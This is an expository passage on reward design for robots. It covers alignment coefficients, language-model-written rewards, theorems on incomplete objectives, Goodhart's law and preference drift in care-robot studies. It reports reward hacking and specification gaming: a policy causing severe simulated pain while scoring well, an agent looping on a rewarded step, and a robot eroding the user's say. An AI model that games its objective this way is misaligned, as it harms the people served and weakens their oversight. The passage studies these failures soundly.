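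The designer can raise the crash penalty above 90, which brings the coefficient to 1, a perfect score. But at a penalty of 91, a car that crashes on one trip in a hundred still averages about 9 points, more than the parked car. The coefficient reflects only the comparisons that someone made, and nobody compared these two options, so the indifference-point calculation remains useful.

Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the coefficient. The proven-safe form of shaping doesn't change it either, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same situations. Muslimani and colleagues advise choosing visibly different kinds of trajectories. On the hungry-and-thirsty grid, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200.

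They then asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for that grid, some of them taken from the study by Booth and colleagues. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the formulas, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. They also reported less mental effort with the coefficient. However, the "expert" ranking used to calculate the coefficient came from the task's own measure of success, so it had none of the errors a person would make. The comparison also didn't count the time a person would need to produce a ranking.

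Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, made the task more realistic. Eleven practitioners tuned eight reward weights from scratch for a simulated lunar lander. One author acted as the expert and chose the better landing in 148 pairs of clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Everyone could see the returns of both landings in each pair, and six of the eleven also saw the coefficient. Landers trained on the rewards from those six reached the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five.

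The difference just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test, and it is fragile. The control group's average was 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. With five people, that is possible only if one person's lander almost always reached the pad and the other four people's landers almost never did. If one more person in that group had succeeded, the gap would have halved. The coefficient didn't save much work either. People with it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for people without it. These results led the team to train rewards directly on a person's comparisons instead.

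### Rewards written by language models

Another way to save labour is to have a language model write the reward as code and revise it after each round of training. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried this on a racing video game, with the instruction to win while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten rewards and the system trained drivers on five. A second model, which could also process video, compared the drivers in pairs, and one of the researchers commented on the winner.

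The team took its limits on collisions and time off the track from an existing expert-designed driver, and all ten runs ended with a driver that stayed within them. Three of the ten also had a better average finishing position than the expert-designed driver. When a language model wrote the comments instead of the researcher, only three runs in ten stayed within the limits. The models involved, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are well behind current ones, so the gap may have narrowed. But the automated version lacked the researcher's knowledge of what good racing looks like.

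Ma and colleagues also used the alignment coefficient to choose which five rewards to train. They later found that it needed about 100 comparisons to predict the better driver clearly more often than chance. Each round had supplied only ten, so choosing rewards this way probably helped little. Twelve well-chosen trajectories may be enough on a toy grid, but that number is a poor guide to how many comparisons a racing car needs.

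*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such systems. Its developers rebuilt 14 published methods as settings of one shared program, so that differences in the results come from the methods rather than incidental details of the code. They ran six of the methods on simulated tasks from four collections. In Meta-World, a robot arm pushes, places and opens things, and in Assistax, one feeds and scratches a simulated patient and brushes the patient's teeth. The other two cover simpler moving bodies and a humanoid.

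In a typical search, the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote eight rewards in each of five rounds, and the program trained a policy on each one. Each task also comes with a hand-written *reference reward*, which the language model was not given. But most methods picked each round's winner by its score on the reference reward or by a built-in signal of success.

The team also tested 30 refinements to the loop, such as showing the model its earlier attempts, but only four clearly helped. Later rounds mostly adjusted weights and did not bring the rewards closer to the reference reward. On Meta-World, the distance from the reference shrank significantly in one of 40 combinations of method and task and grew in ten, although the trained policies improved. Reference rewards have faults too, so moving away from them isn't necessarily a loss. But a rising score is weak evidence that the language model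 is getting closer to what the task's author intended.

In the scratching task, a policy can score well and still press hard enough to cause severe pain. One policy earned at least 75% of the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did badly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent the patient's preferences.

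To find out how well benchmark scores match human judgement, two of the paper's authors rated 257 video clips for whether the robot had completed its task. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. The rank correlation between their ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 on Meta-World and 0.36 on the assistive tasks. The 95% interval for the assistive tasks ran from 0 to 0.76, so the true correlation there could be anywhere from zero to almost as high as on Meta-World.

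The raters gave the assistive clips higher marks than the benchmark did because they could see the arm reach the patient but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the skin, so the lower number doesn't prove that the assistive scores are wrong. Trial and error depends on watching the robot, and a video doesn't show how hard an arm is pressing. Using a model as the judge doesn't solve this problem. Its ratings differed most from the benchmark on the best policies, so it is least reliable in the late rounds, when the remaining faults are small.

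### Correcting the objective or fitting the test

A revision is legitimate if the designer can name an outcome that the reward scores wrongly, and would consider that score wrong whichever algorithm had trained the robot. Raising the crash penalty is legitimate if the reward scores a reckless trip above leaving the car parked. So is penalising force on the patient's arm, because three kilonewtons would hurt the patient however the robot was trained. In the study by Booth and colleagues, half of the experts named some kind of error before at least one of their changes. Changes that only help the robot learn belong in the shaping or the training settings.

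Other revisions are justified only by a higher score or a better-looking video. A designer adjusts a weight until the car gets through one junction, or a language model changes the reward's coefficients and the benchmark score rises. The new reward may be better, but showing that takes evidence the designer didn't tune on. The designer can train with a different algorithm, try layouts that played no part in the tuning, as Ratner and colleagues did with 100 new grid worlds, or hold back some of a person's comparisons. The lunar-lander expert, for example, judged 133 pairs that the participants never saw. For an assistive arm, the evidence should also include force-sensor readings. Once a designer has changed the reward in response to a held-back test, that test has become part of the tuning, and the next revision needs a new one.

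## Why optimising an incomplete objective eventually makes people worse off

A robot whose objective leaves out something its users value may do no harm at first, and may even improve their lives for a while. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under fairly general conditions, if the robot keeps optimising, its users end up worse off than when it started.

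### A home robot with half an objective

In the model, a person values L features of the world, and more of each is always better. The robot's objective includes only J of them (J < L). Resources such as time, space and attention are limited, so once they run out, the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. Each feature has a floor below which it can't fall. The robot changes the world gradually and, given enough time, reaches the highest score possible.

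Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content, but the same arithmetic fits a robot in the home. Suppose someone values the robot's speed, the tasks it gets done, quiet, and having a say in what it does. The total value to them is the sum of these four features. None can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. This limit on the squares represents limited resources, and it means each further improvement in a feature uses more of those resources than the last.

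The designer rewards only speed and tasks done. In the table, the robot raises each of these by half a point a week.

| Week | Speed | Tasks done | Quiet | User's say | Robot's score | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Soon after | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

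The squares add up to only 82 at the start, so for the first two weeks the robot uses spare resources and every change it makes is an improvement. A user trial that ended then would be a success. After that, each gain in speed reduces quiet and the user's say. The robot's score keeps rising, but the person's value falls, and during the sixth week it drops below its starting level. The last step has the worst trade-off, adding 0.14 to the robot's score and subtracting nearly 1.9 from the person's value.

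An objective that includes any two of the four features ends at 14.1, and even one that includes three ends at 17.3, both below the original 18.

### The two theorems

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every feature the objective omits ends up at its floor. If quiet, an omitted feature, were still above its floor, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase speed, and score higher, so the state would not be final. This holds for any objective that rises with each feature it includes, however carefully the designer chose the weights. The outcome may be harmless if the person cares little about the omitted features or can live comfortably with them at their floors.

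Theorem 2 gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. One is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. If so, optimising an incomplete objective leaves the person's value below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The result doesn't depend on which features the designer included or on the learning algorithm. Conversely, if the condition about pushing the world too far fails, a robot could push at least one incomplete objective to its limit while the person's value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

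In the home example, the floors at zero stop the fall at 14.1. The person is still worse off than at the start, but unlike in Theorem 2, the loss is limited.

Why would the condition hold in practice? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer with a quantity they call *sensitivity*, which is how much the person's value rises when the robot spends one more unit of resources on a feature. If U is the person's value, C measures the resources in use and sᵢ is the level of feature i, then

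sensitivity of feature i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the home, this is 1/(2sᵢ). It is 0.1 for every feature in week 2. By week 6 it has fallen to 0.07 for speed and risen to 0.5 for quiet, so resources would do the person seven times as much good if the robot used them for quiet instead of speed. The condition holds under ordinary diminishing returns, where sensitivities shrink towards zero as features grow, as long as the features contribute separately to value and to resource use, and the resources needed for an extra unit never fall to almost nothing.

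### What checking in can achieve

A person who checks on the robot after two weeks can switch it off, or tell it to stop changing things, and keep the full 20 points. After four weeks, they have lost only half a point from the peak. After six weeks, they would have been better off never starting it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended the model so that the person can give the robot a new objective, or turn it off, at regular intervals. If they assume nothing about how the robot behaves between those points, the guaranteed benefit is zero. The robot could raise its score by wrecking the quiet of the house for a tiny gain in speed. Someone who has to plan for that can only turn the robot off immediately.

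They then assume that the robot is *efficient*, which means that it lowers an omitted feature only when that allows it to improve the features it is scored on. Under that assumption, interaction works if the person rewards the J features with the highest sensitivities at each check-in. Small enough changes are then certain to make the person better off, because the robot moves resources from features the person cares less about to features they care more about. In week 0, speed and tasks done have sensitivities of 0.125 and the other two features have sensitivities of 0.1, so the designer's objective was right for that week, but it became wrong because the robot succeeded in improving speed and tasks done.

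The guarantee requires the robot to be slow relative to its supervision. Its rate of change multiplied by the time between check-ins must stay within the range over which the same features remain the most sensitive. A robot that works twice as fast therefore needs checking at least twice as often. The guarantee stops holding when some of the J + 1 highest sensitivities become too close to identify the top J. In the home example, this happens at the best possible state, where all four sensitivities are equal, but in other cases it can happen sooner.

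Another remedy in the paper is a robot that holds every omitted feature constant. Any increase in its score then benefits the person, though the robot may stop short of the best state. It does reach the best state if, at each check-in, the person rewards only the most and least sensitive features and the robot holds the rest constant. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that engineers don't know how to build a robot that leaves alone the many things nobody has told it about.

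### Whether people can do their part

The case for interaction assumes a very capable person, who must know their own sensitivities to choose the right objective at each check-in. These sensitivities depend on the machinery as well as on taste. Someone bothered by the noise may not know how much a quieter setting would slow the machine, and an engineer who knows that may not know how much the noise matters to them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work, so their theorem shows what accurate answers would achieve, not that people can give them.

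Mistakes do little harm while there are spare resources. If the person wrongly rewarded quiet and their own say in week 0, value would still rise from 18 to about 19.7 before it began to fall. Once all the resources are in use, rewarding the wrong features does harm immediately. Users might find it easier to say whether they would accept a slightly slower robot if it were quieter. They would only have to rank two options, although somebody would still have to make sure that both are possible.

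In the model, the person also sees everything that has changed since the last check-in. Real users see the finished chores long before they notice a sore neck or a carer who visits less often. The modelled person's preferences stay fixed too, whereas real people's preferences change while they live with a robot.

In the home example, one of the omitted features is the user's say, which falls from 5 to 1 by week 6. A person who checks late therefore finds a worse home and has less power to fix it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the robot not hinder people from changing its objective. A designer who relies on check-ins would have to protect people's ability to do this separately, since an objective that omits it gives the robot a reason to trade it away.

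### Where the argument doesn't apply

Setting minimum levels for the features an objective omits can stop it from making people worse off. In the example, if a volume limiter kept the level of quiet from falling below 3 and a fixed set of user controls did the same for the user's say, the robot would finish at 18.8, better than the starting 18. The designer has to know about those two features to protect them, but doesn't have to work out how much each is worth.

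The person can also end up better off if the home starts in a poor state. If all four features begin at 2, the home is worth 8, and even the final state of 14.1 is a large improvement. The right comparison may be with what would have happened if nobody had deployed an agent, rather than with the starting state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses this baseline. Suppose the person's strength is failing, and without the robot the home would have slid to 12. Then 14.1 is disappointing but still better than having no robot. The paper reserves "catastrophic" for outcomes well below the baseline, in which the agent undoes much of what people have built up. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline but is far from catastrophic.

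The theorems also assume that the robot can always gain more of a rewarded feature by giving up some of an omitted one. Sometimes it can't, because the two are physically linked. For example, if an arm spills less when it moves smoothly, and smooth movement is also quiet, then penalising spills also keeps the arm quiet. Such links may not last, since a better motor might break them.

Present robots are also far from fully optimising any objective. A feeding arm that takes a minute or more for each bite could become much faster before its speed did the user much harm. This protection weakens as the software improves. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) warns that more capable models can exploit subtler gaps between a proxy and the true objective, and gives the example of a car that should "drive safely and comfortably". An objective that was harmless before a software upgrade may therefore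 need checking again afterwards, even if nobody has edited it.

Another objection, which Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, comes from the philosopher Neth, who argues that the model covers only objectives that leave features out. A designer might instead include every feature but combine them too simply, and Cross and colleagues show that this can also go badly. In their example, software controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings.

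| Setting | Value to people | Value to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The software's judgements match people's for three settings out of four, yet it still chooses the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that a single wrongly judged state can be enough to cause such a failure in a finite world where people rate no state as perfect. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, so software could match people's judgements on 99.9% of them and still pick the worst one. The theorem shows only that such an objective exists and could pass the test, not that training is likely to produce it. A designer who knew about the crash would test that setting.

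### When a fixed proxy is good enough

The general pattern, called *Goodhart's law*, is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Plenty of proxies still work, so the law doesn't hold in every case. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) separates the cases by writing the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the proxy and ξ is the error, and considering outcomes with higher and higher M. In the harmless cases, G stays high or keeps rising, while in the strong form of the law it falls as M rises.

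According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), much depends on whether the goal or the error in measuring it more often takes extreme values. A feeding arm, for example, might judge comfort by filming the user's face. If the measurement errors are always small, the top-scoring motions will be comfortable. If the system sometimes records perfect comfort when the camera loses sight of the face, a search through enough motions will find the ones that block the camera. Those motions are rare, so a designer who tried twenty random motions would probably conclude that the measure worked.

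A practical way to use a flawed proxy is to keep the robot close to behaviour that people already know. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a *reference policy*, such as the robot's current software. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations that this policy encounters. Nobody knows the true reward, so they train a new policy to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits the correlation. They prove that

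improvement over the reference ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(d − g²)

Here g is the new policy's gain in proxy reward, and d measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy's. Both the gain and the improvement are in standard deviations. With r = 0.7 and g = 1, a departure of d = 1.5 guarantees an improvement of about 0.2. If the robot needs a departure of d = 3 for the same gain, the bound falls to about −0.3, and the new policy might be worse than the reference. The guarantee also no longer holds if the robot enters situations that the reference policy never meets, because the correlation doesn't cover them.

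Liu and colleagues tested the method on five simulated problems, none with a physical robot. One was pandemic policy, where the proxy left out a political cost that the true reward included. Their policies did better than an earlier method's under worst-case rewards, which they were trained for, but were only competitive on the true reward. The method's weak point is the choice of r, which describes how the proxy relates to a true reward that nobody can see. The researchers had no principled way to select r, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. For a home robot, the formula is more useful as a warning that a high proxy score earned by unfamiliar behaviour deserves less trust than the same score earned by familiar behaviour.

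### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

An objective can also fail because it rewards something extra. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study rewards that credit steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. A robot cook can illustrate their three-state example. Most of the time nobody needs a meal, but at each time step there is a 1% chance that someone will. The robot then prepares food, which scores −1 for the noise and mess it causes the household, and serves it, which scores 20. It can also keep preparing food instead of serving it.

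A robot that serves every meal earns 19 points in about 102 steps, or 0.19 a step. If the reward function gives preparation +1 instead of −1, because people like to see dinner on its way, serving every meal earns 21 points, or 0.21 a step. But preparing food for ever earns 1 point a step. The robot therefore never serves anything, and the household gets −1 a step, the worst result possible.

The mistaken bonus is only a twentieth of the value of a meal. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, leads to the same result if the goal is valuable enough and can be reached rarely enough. They name two warning signs: the robot can't reach the valuable states often, and it can repeat at will a step towards them that is unpleasant in itself. Many household jobs fit this description.

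Designers create such bonuses when they shape a reward by hand, unless they use the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe, which gives a robot nothing extra for continuing to prepare. Learned rewards can have the same fault. People who compare clips of a robot tend to favour the one that leaves it better placed for the future, but the usual learning method rewards whatever the robot does in the clip. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

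They concede that their exact definition of mixing is probably too strict for real reward functions. The household would also notice a robot that chopped vegetables all night, and the manufacturer would fix it. They answer that the repaired robot may settle on some other intermediate step. That seems plausible for a long task with many stages, but their theorem covers only the three-state example.

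### If the robot were extremely capable

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same three researchers, takes the argument to its limit. It concerns fixed objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The agent knows its environment and always finds the behaviour with the highest score. Under the paper's conditions, the number of bits of information about people's wishes that a safe objective must contain is at least

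(1/a) × D(v ‖ u)

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, u is roughly the value that results from optimising an arbitrary objective, and D is a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. The quantity a is the best average chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. When a is small, the agent cannot reach most of the good outcomes a designer could describe, so the objective has to identify a great many alternatives.

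With invented values of v = 0.5, u = 0.01 and a = one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits. Each time a person says which of two behaviours is better, they supply at most one bit. At 200 answers a day, they would need about 32 years.

The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This is far too pessimistic for a home robot, since someone who dislikes having soup spilled in their lap on Monday will dislike it on Tuesday too. The paper also considers outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argues that the requirement can remain enormous because whole groups may be hard to reach. This argument requires further assumptions about which outcomes an agent can reach. No existing feeding arm or car resembles the agent in the theorem, so the result is a reason for caution about much more capable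 machines but has little bearing on the next model of robot arm.

The paper's result for limited machines is more encouraging. However little information an agent has about people's wishes, there is a proxy that beats the baseline, provided that the agent optimises it gently enough. This matches the home example, where a poor objective was worth following for two weeks. Limiting a robot in this way also limits how much good it can do. The paper suggests instead that the objective be updated continually as the robot works, through feedback on what it has done and questions about outcomes it is unsure of. The researchers leave open whether, and under what conditions, updating would be enough to prevent catastrophe.

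## How people's wishes change while they live with a robot

The home robot in the last section could make its user worse off even though the user's preferences stayed fixed. Real users also change what they want from a robot over time, which is called *preference drift*. One resident of a care facility told researchers that a robot should deliver the mail in silence, but after a single visit wanted it to talk.

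A new request doesn't always mean a new preference. Someone may always want a cup within reach, which means in their hand on a good day and on the table when their hands shake. A fixed reward can fail because its weights are out of date, or because it ignores something that determines the right action that day, such as whether the person's hands are shaking. Changing the weights fixes the first problem, but the second requires another input.

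Studies of repeated use suggest five reasons why people's requests change: the novelty wears off, they discover what they want, their health or ability changes, a new situation arises, or they want more control than the most efficient help allows. A robot's behaviour can also change its user's preferences, which is a separate problem.

### Novelty wearing off

For *Between Fear and Trust* (2022), Zafrani lent 19 people aged 75 to 97 an exercise robot called Gymmy for six weeks during the Covid pandemic. Gymmy demonstrated arm exercises, set memory and arithmetic games, led relaxation sessions, and logged each use. The participants filled in weekly surveys, and Zafrani interviewed them before and after the trial. From the interviews, Zafrani sorted them into nine "Fans", who enjoyed the robot, and ten "Skeptics", who ended up disappointed. The paper's usage table covers all the Fans and nine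 of the Skeptics.

| Average uses in week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Skeptics | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

Two Skeptics said they had enjoyed the robot only at the beginning. Most of the Skeptics already had varied exercise habits, such as swimming and cycling, and their biggest complaint was that Gymmy was too easy. They also found it slow and missed having exercises for their legs. Most of the Fans had done little more than walk. Zafrani thinks a robot that matched its exercises to each person's fitness might have given the Skeptics a better experience. If so, the decline came partly from a poor fit that took a week or two to notice, rather than only from novelty wearing off, and new games at the same level would not have helped.

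The Fans' use fell by 27% between the first week and the last, almost as much as the Skeptics' 34%. Most of the Fans' decline came from two people who didn't use the robot at all in week six, although both spoke well of it. One Skeptic averaged 4.7 uses a week, more than the average Fan, but told Zafrani that she had had enough. Three Skeptics said they had kept going out of a sense of commitment. The Skeptics' weekly satisfaction ratings were only slightly lower than the Fans', and their disappointment became clear only in the final interviews. A designer who relied on the log or the weekly ratings would have misjudged several people's lasting satisfaction.

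A robot can also become tiresome by repeating itself. Lim, Robb and colleagues (2023), in *Feeding the Coffee Habit*, put a robot barista in a university common room for six weeks. It took spoken orders, remembered each customer's usual drink and avoided repeating topics of small talk. Of the 53 people who signed up, 21 completed the surveys at both the start and the end. Their negative attitudes towards robots in general barely changed, from 2.39 to 2.40 on a five-point scale, and 15 of them said they would continue using the robot. But six wanted less repetition, a complaint that a general attitude scale is too broad to pick up. One was tired of hearing every day where to put the loyalty card. The robot kept suggesting an extra shot of coffee to another, who wondered whether they always looked tired.

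Under a fixed reward that gives a point for each clear instruction, the fiftieth repetition scores the same as the first, because the reward has no term for what the person has already heard or done. Suppose the loyalty-card instruction is worth 3 points to a newcomer and loses half a point for each earlier visit. By the seventh visit it is worth nothing, and after that it does harm. The robot can calculate this only if it counts the visits and includes the count in the current state. If novelty were wearing off, people's interest would fall even though the robot worked as well as ever, and would recover when the content changed.

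Interest in a robot doesn't always fall over time. Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children with Autism*, placed a tabletop robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven, for 41 days on average. Kiwi offered maths games on a tablet and adjusted the difficulty and its hints to each child. The seven children with enough usable video were engaged for 65% of the time on average, with no significant trend over the month. The children's scores rose by about seven points on each of two standard maths tests. But every child had a robot designed to adapt, so nobody can tell whether the adaptation held their interest or improved their maths.

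*On the impact of robot personalization on human-robot interaction* (Yang, Vindolet and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison by Ligthart and colleagues (2022) in which children's interest in talking to an ordinary robot declined over repeated sessions. Interest stayed high among children whose robot remembered their preferences and choices and used them in a continuing story.

An early decline may also reverse. Lim and colleagues cite de Graaf and colleagues' study of robots in homes, in which users' experience worsened at first, then improved with longer use. A six-week trial could end near the low point.

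### Finding out what one wants

People who have never lived with a robot have to guess what they will want from it. *Situated Participatory Design* (2023) compared such guesses with experience in a senior living facility. In an hour-long session, each of nine residents designed a task for a wheeled, one-armed robot and then tried it out. The robot was to return on two other days for about 15 minutes each, with two researchers controlling its movements and speech from out of sight. One resident had been curious about the idea of a robot but found its presence so distressing that they withdrew. Most of the others changed their designs significantly, though some changed little.

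The resident who wanted silent mail deliveries had not expected the robot to be so slow, or to be out of view as it entered the apartment. After the first visit, they asked for spoken updates. After the second, they thought the updates worked much better and wanted the robot to hold a conversation too. Another resident asked for the morning newspaper, but it reached the building late, so the robot delivered it late. That resident decided newspaper delivery was a poor task for a robot and asked for ice for an afternoon cocktail instead. A third couldn't answer questions about how the robot should behave, but gave it instructions naturally once it was in the room with the mail.

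The resident with the mail may always have wanted to know what the robot was doing. They learned that they would not be able to tell if this robot worked silently in this apartment. The original reward had no term for whether the person can follow what the robot is doing, and adjusting the weights on speed and quiet would not have added one. The resident who switched to ice needed the robot to do a different task.

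A designer can also treat early answers as uncertain, so that a few days of experience can outweigh them. Changes of this kind should come soon after someone first experiences a behaviour and should last when the same conditions return, but two short visits are too few to check this. The researchers also asked after each visit whether the resident wanted to change anything, which may have encouraged suggestions. Because people were operating the robot, it had delays that a finished product might not have.

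People can be wrong even about behaviour they know well. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues used a driving simulator to test the common assumption that passengers want a car to copy their own driving. Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, but believed it was their own. Their preferences also varied with the traffic situation.

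A car that learned its reward by copying its owner's driving would therefore tend to drive more aggressively than the owner wants as a passenger. The experiment did not follow people through months of real journeys, so it does not show whether passengers want a faster ride once they trust the car, or a gentler one once they start reading on the way to work.

### Changing health and ability

The Kiwi robot's reward shows that a fixed objective can keep up with some changes in a person. Each maths game had five levels of difficulty. A game at level *c* earned the software *c* points if the child made no more than five mistakes, and −*c* points otherwise. If *q* is the child's chance of staying within five mistakes, the average reward is

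*cq* − *c*(1 − *q*) = *c*(2*q* − 1)

If a child always succeeds at level 2, the software earns 2 points per game at that level. If the child would succeed in 70% of games at level 4, the software would average 1.6 points there, so it should stay at level 2. Once practice raises the child's success rate at level 4 to 80%, the average rises to 2.4 points and the software should switch to level 4. Nobody has to edit the reward, because it already includes a measurement that reflects the child's ability.

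However, the software needed more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, before the difficulty levels began to settle, and the children completed only about 14 sessions on average. It treated each of the ten games separately, which gave it 50 combinations of game and level to learn about, so 100 games allowed just two attempts at each. Software that applied what it learned in one game to the others should need fewer games.

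The reward also lacked a term for engagement. Among the seven children with usable video, those whose best level was low were less engaged. Clabaugh and colleagues suspect that these children had to play many games that were too hard for them while the software was still learning. One of the oldest children found even the top level too easy. Changing the reward could not have helped that child, because the robot had no harder level to offer.

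Ability can also change within hours. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2023) draws on the study of residents' designs and on earlier work shadowing caregivers. It describes a resident whose dexterity and mobility varied greatly depending on whether they had recently taken their medication. Another resident sometimes couldn't hear the robot because they weren't wearing their hearing aid or its batteries had run out. Stegner and colleagues also found that residents' wishes could change with their mood.

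Suppose a resident can take a cup from the robot's gripper on six deliveries out of ten and otherwise needs it on the table. A robot that always hands the cup over gets four deliveries wrong, and one that always uses the table gets six wrong. Updating the reward weights every night wouldn't solve this, because the robot can't infer from yesterday's complaints whether the resident has taken this morning's medication. The reward needs the resident's current ability as an input. The problem would come and go with medication, fatigue or a flat battery. With a progressive illness, it would probably grow over months and mainly affect the actions that depend on the failing ability.

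### New situations

Several surprises in the care facility came from the residents' surroundings rather than their health or tastes. One resident behaved differently towards the robot because a visitor was there when it brought the mail. Another had left a scooter where the robot needed to go, so the researchers had to find another way to hand over a water bottle. Stegner and colleagues mention loud televisions and a sing-along in a nearby common room, both of which make it harder to talk to a robot.

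Meals at home vary just as much. The man who used a feeding arm for five days snacked while working, ate dinner with a caregiver and ate dinner while watching a film. Amal Nanavati, who led that research, explains in the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025) that laboratory studies control every other aspect of a meal to test one component. They therefore miss this variety. According to ICT&health's *Robotic arm helps paraplegic patient eat independently*, conditions in the home interfered with the arm's standard functions, although tests of eating in bed and in low light succeeded.

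If a feeding robot's reward was fitted to meals eaten alone at a well-lit table, it has no inputs for company, posture or lighting. Company matters because a bite that is well timed for someone watching a film may interrupt someone telling a story. Wishes that change with the situation should change back when it ends. If the person wants the old behaviour back as soon as the guests leave, the robot should have learned that company calls for different timing, rather than changing its reward for every meal.

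Recent feeding systems let users make some of these adjustments themselves. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes FEAST, which lets people state their wishes in speech or text and uses a language model to change the robot's program to match. That removes much of the technical work, but the person still has to notice what is wrong and say so, perhaps in front of guests. According to the paper, building a system that combines individual customisation with social meals, for many kinds of users and settings, is an open challenge.

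### Wanting more control than efficient help allows

Nanavati and colleagues worked with two men with quadriplegia to design a feeding arm that lets the user control each stage of a bite. The user can pause a transfer, go back or send the arm somewhere else. One of the men, who died before the planned trial in his home, had been so uncomfortable with most people feeding him that he would sometimes not eat. With a robot, he said, "it would be me feeding me". Most users rated the arm above caregivers for independence and control, even though it is slow.

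An objective that scores only speed gives the robot a reason to take decisions away from the user. Suppose a user takes eight seconds to choose a piece of food on the phone, and the robot could pick one itself in one second. If the robot loses a point for each second, it scores seven points more per bite by making the choice itself, because the reward has no term for who decides. A designer could give the robot ten points for every choice the user makes, but then it could earn more by asking needless questions. Penalising the robot for making decisions that the user has said they want to make would avoid that problem.

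Some people want to do part of the work themselves. Two residents in the care facility helped the robot without being asked. One held out a hand to guide it to the chair, and the other stepped in when the robot seemed about to hit a pole while throwing away a tissue. The second resident was especially pleased that the robot acknowledged their teamwork. One of Zafrani's Skeptics said before her trial that she didn't want a robot because she loved looking after herself.

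Giving users more control isn't always better, though. Yang and colleagues report a 2021 experiment in which Schneider and Kummert compared an exercise robot that chose the exercises with one that let users choose. People had more trust in the robot that chose for them, found it warmer and more competent, and volunteered more often to repeat the session. They may have seen choosing exercises as a coach's job, whereas deciding when to take a bite of food is far more personal.

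Control also takes effort. One resident told Stegner and colleagues that a robot would be no help if the resident had to get up and open the door for it. In tests of *WAFFLE*, the feeding robot that times bites with wearable sensors, diners accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths in anticipation as the fork approached. Before trying it at home with two people with motor impairments, the team changed the software so that the robot would finish the movement once the fork was within five centimetres of the mouth.

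A user's wish for control may conflict with a caregiver's duties. The three caregivers the researchers interviewed agreed that residents should be able to make requests, but all wanted some supervision of the robot. For example, a resident might ask it for a food that interacts dangerously with their medication.

People who want control would interrupt a robot that is doing the job well, or choose a slower manual setting. None of these studies measured whether that wish grows with time. One resident felt inadequate with the robot and wanted it to tell them what to do, while a regular customer of the coffee robot was tired of its instructions. These were two people with different robots, so their reactions don't show that one person would move from the first attitude to the second, though such a change would be natural.

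### What these studies cannot settle

A fall in use can have several causes. One of Zafrani's Skeptics used Gymmy four times in the first week and once in the last. He said that it had been nice at first because it was new, that the exercises were too easy, and that he would have liked the robot to greet him by name. To separate these explanations, a researcher could offer him new exercises at the same difficulty for two weeks, and then harder ones. If his use rose only with the harder exercises, the robot's main fault was that its exercises had been too easy for him. Because one person's use varies so much from week to week, the researcher would still need to repeat the test with others.

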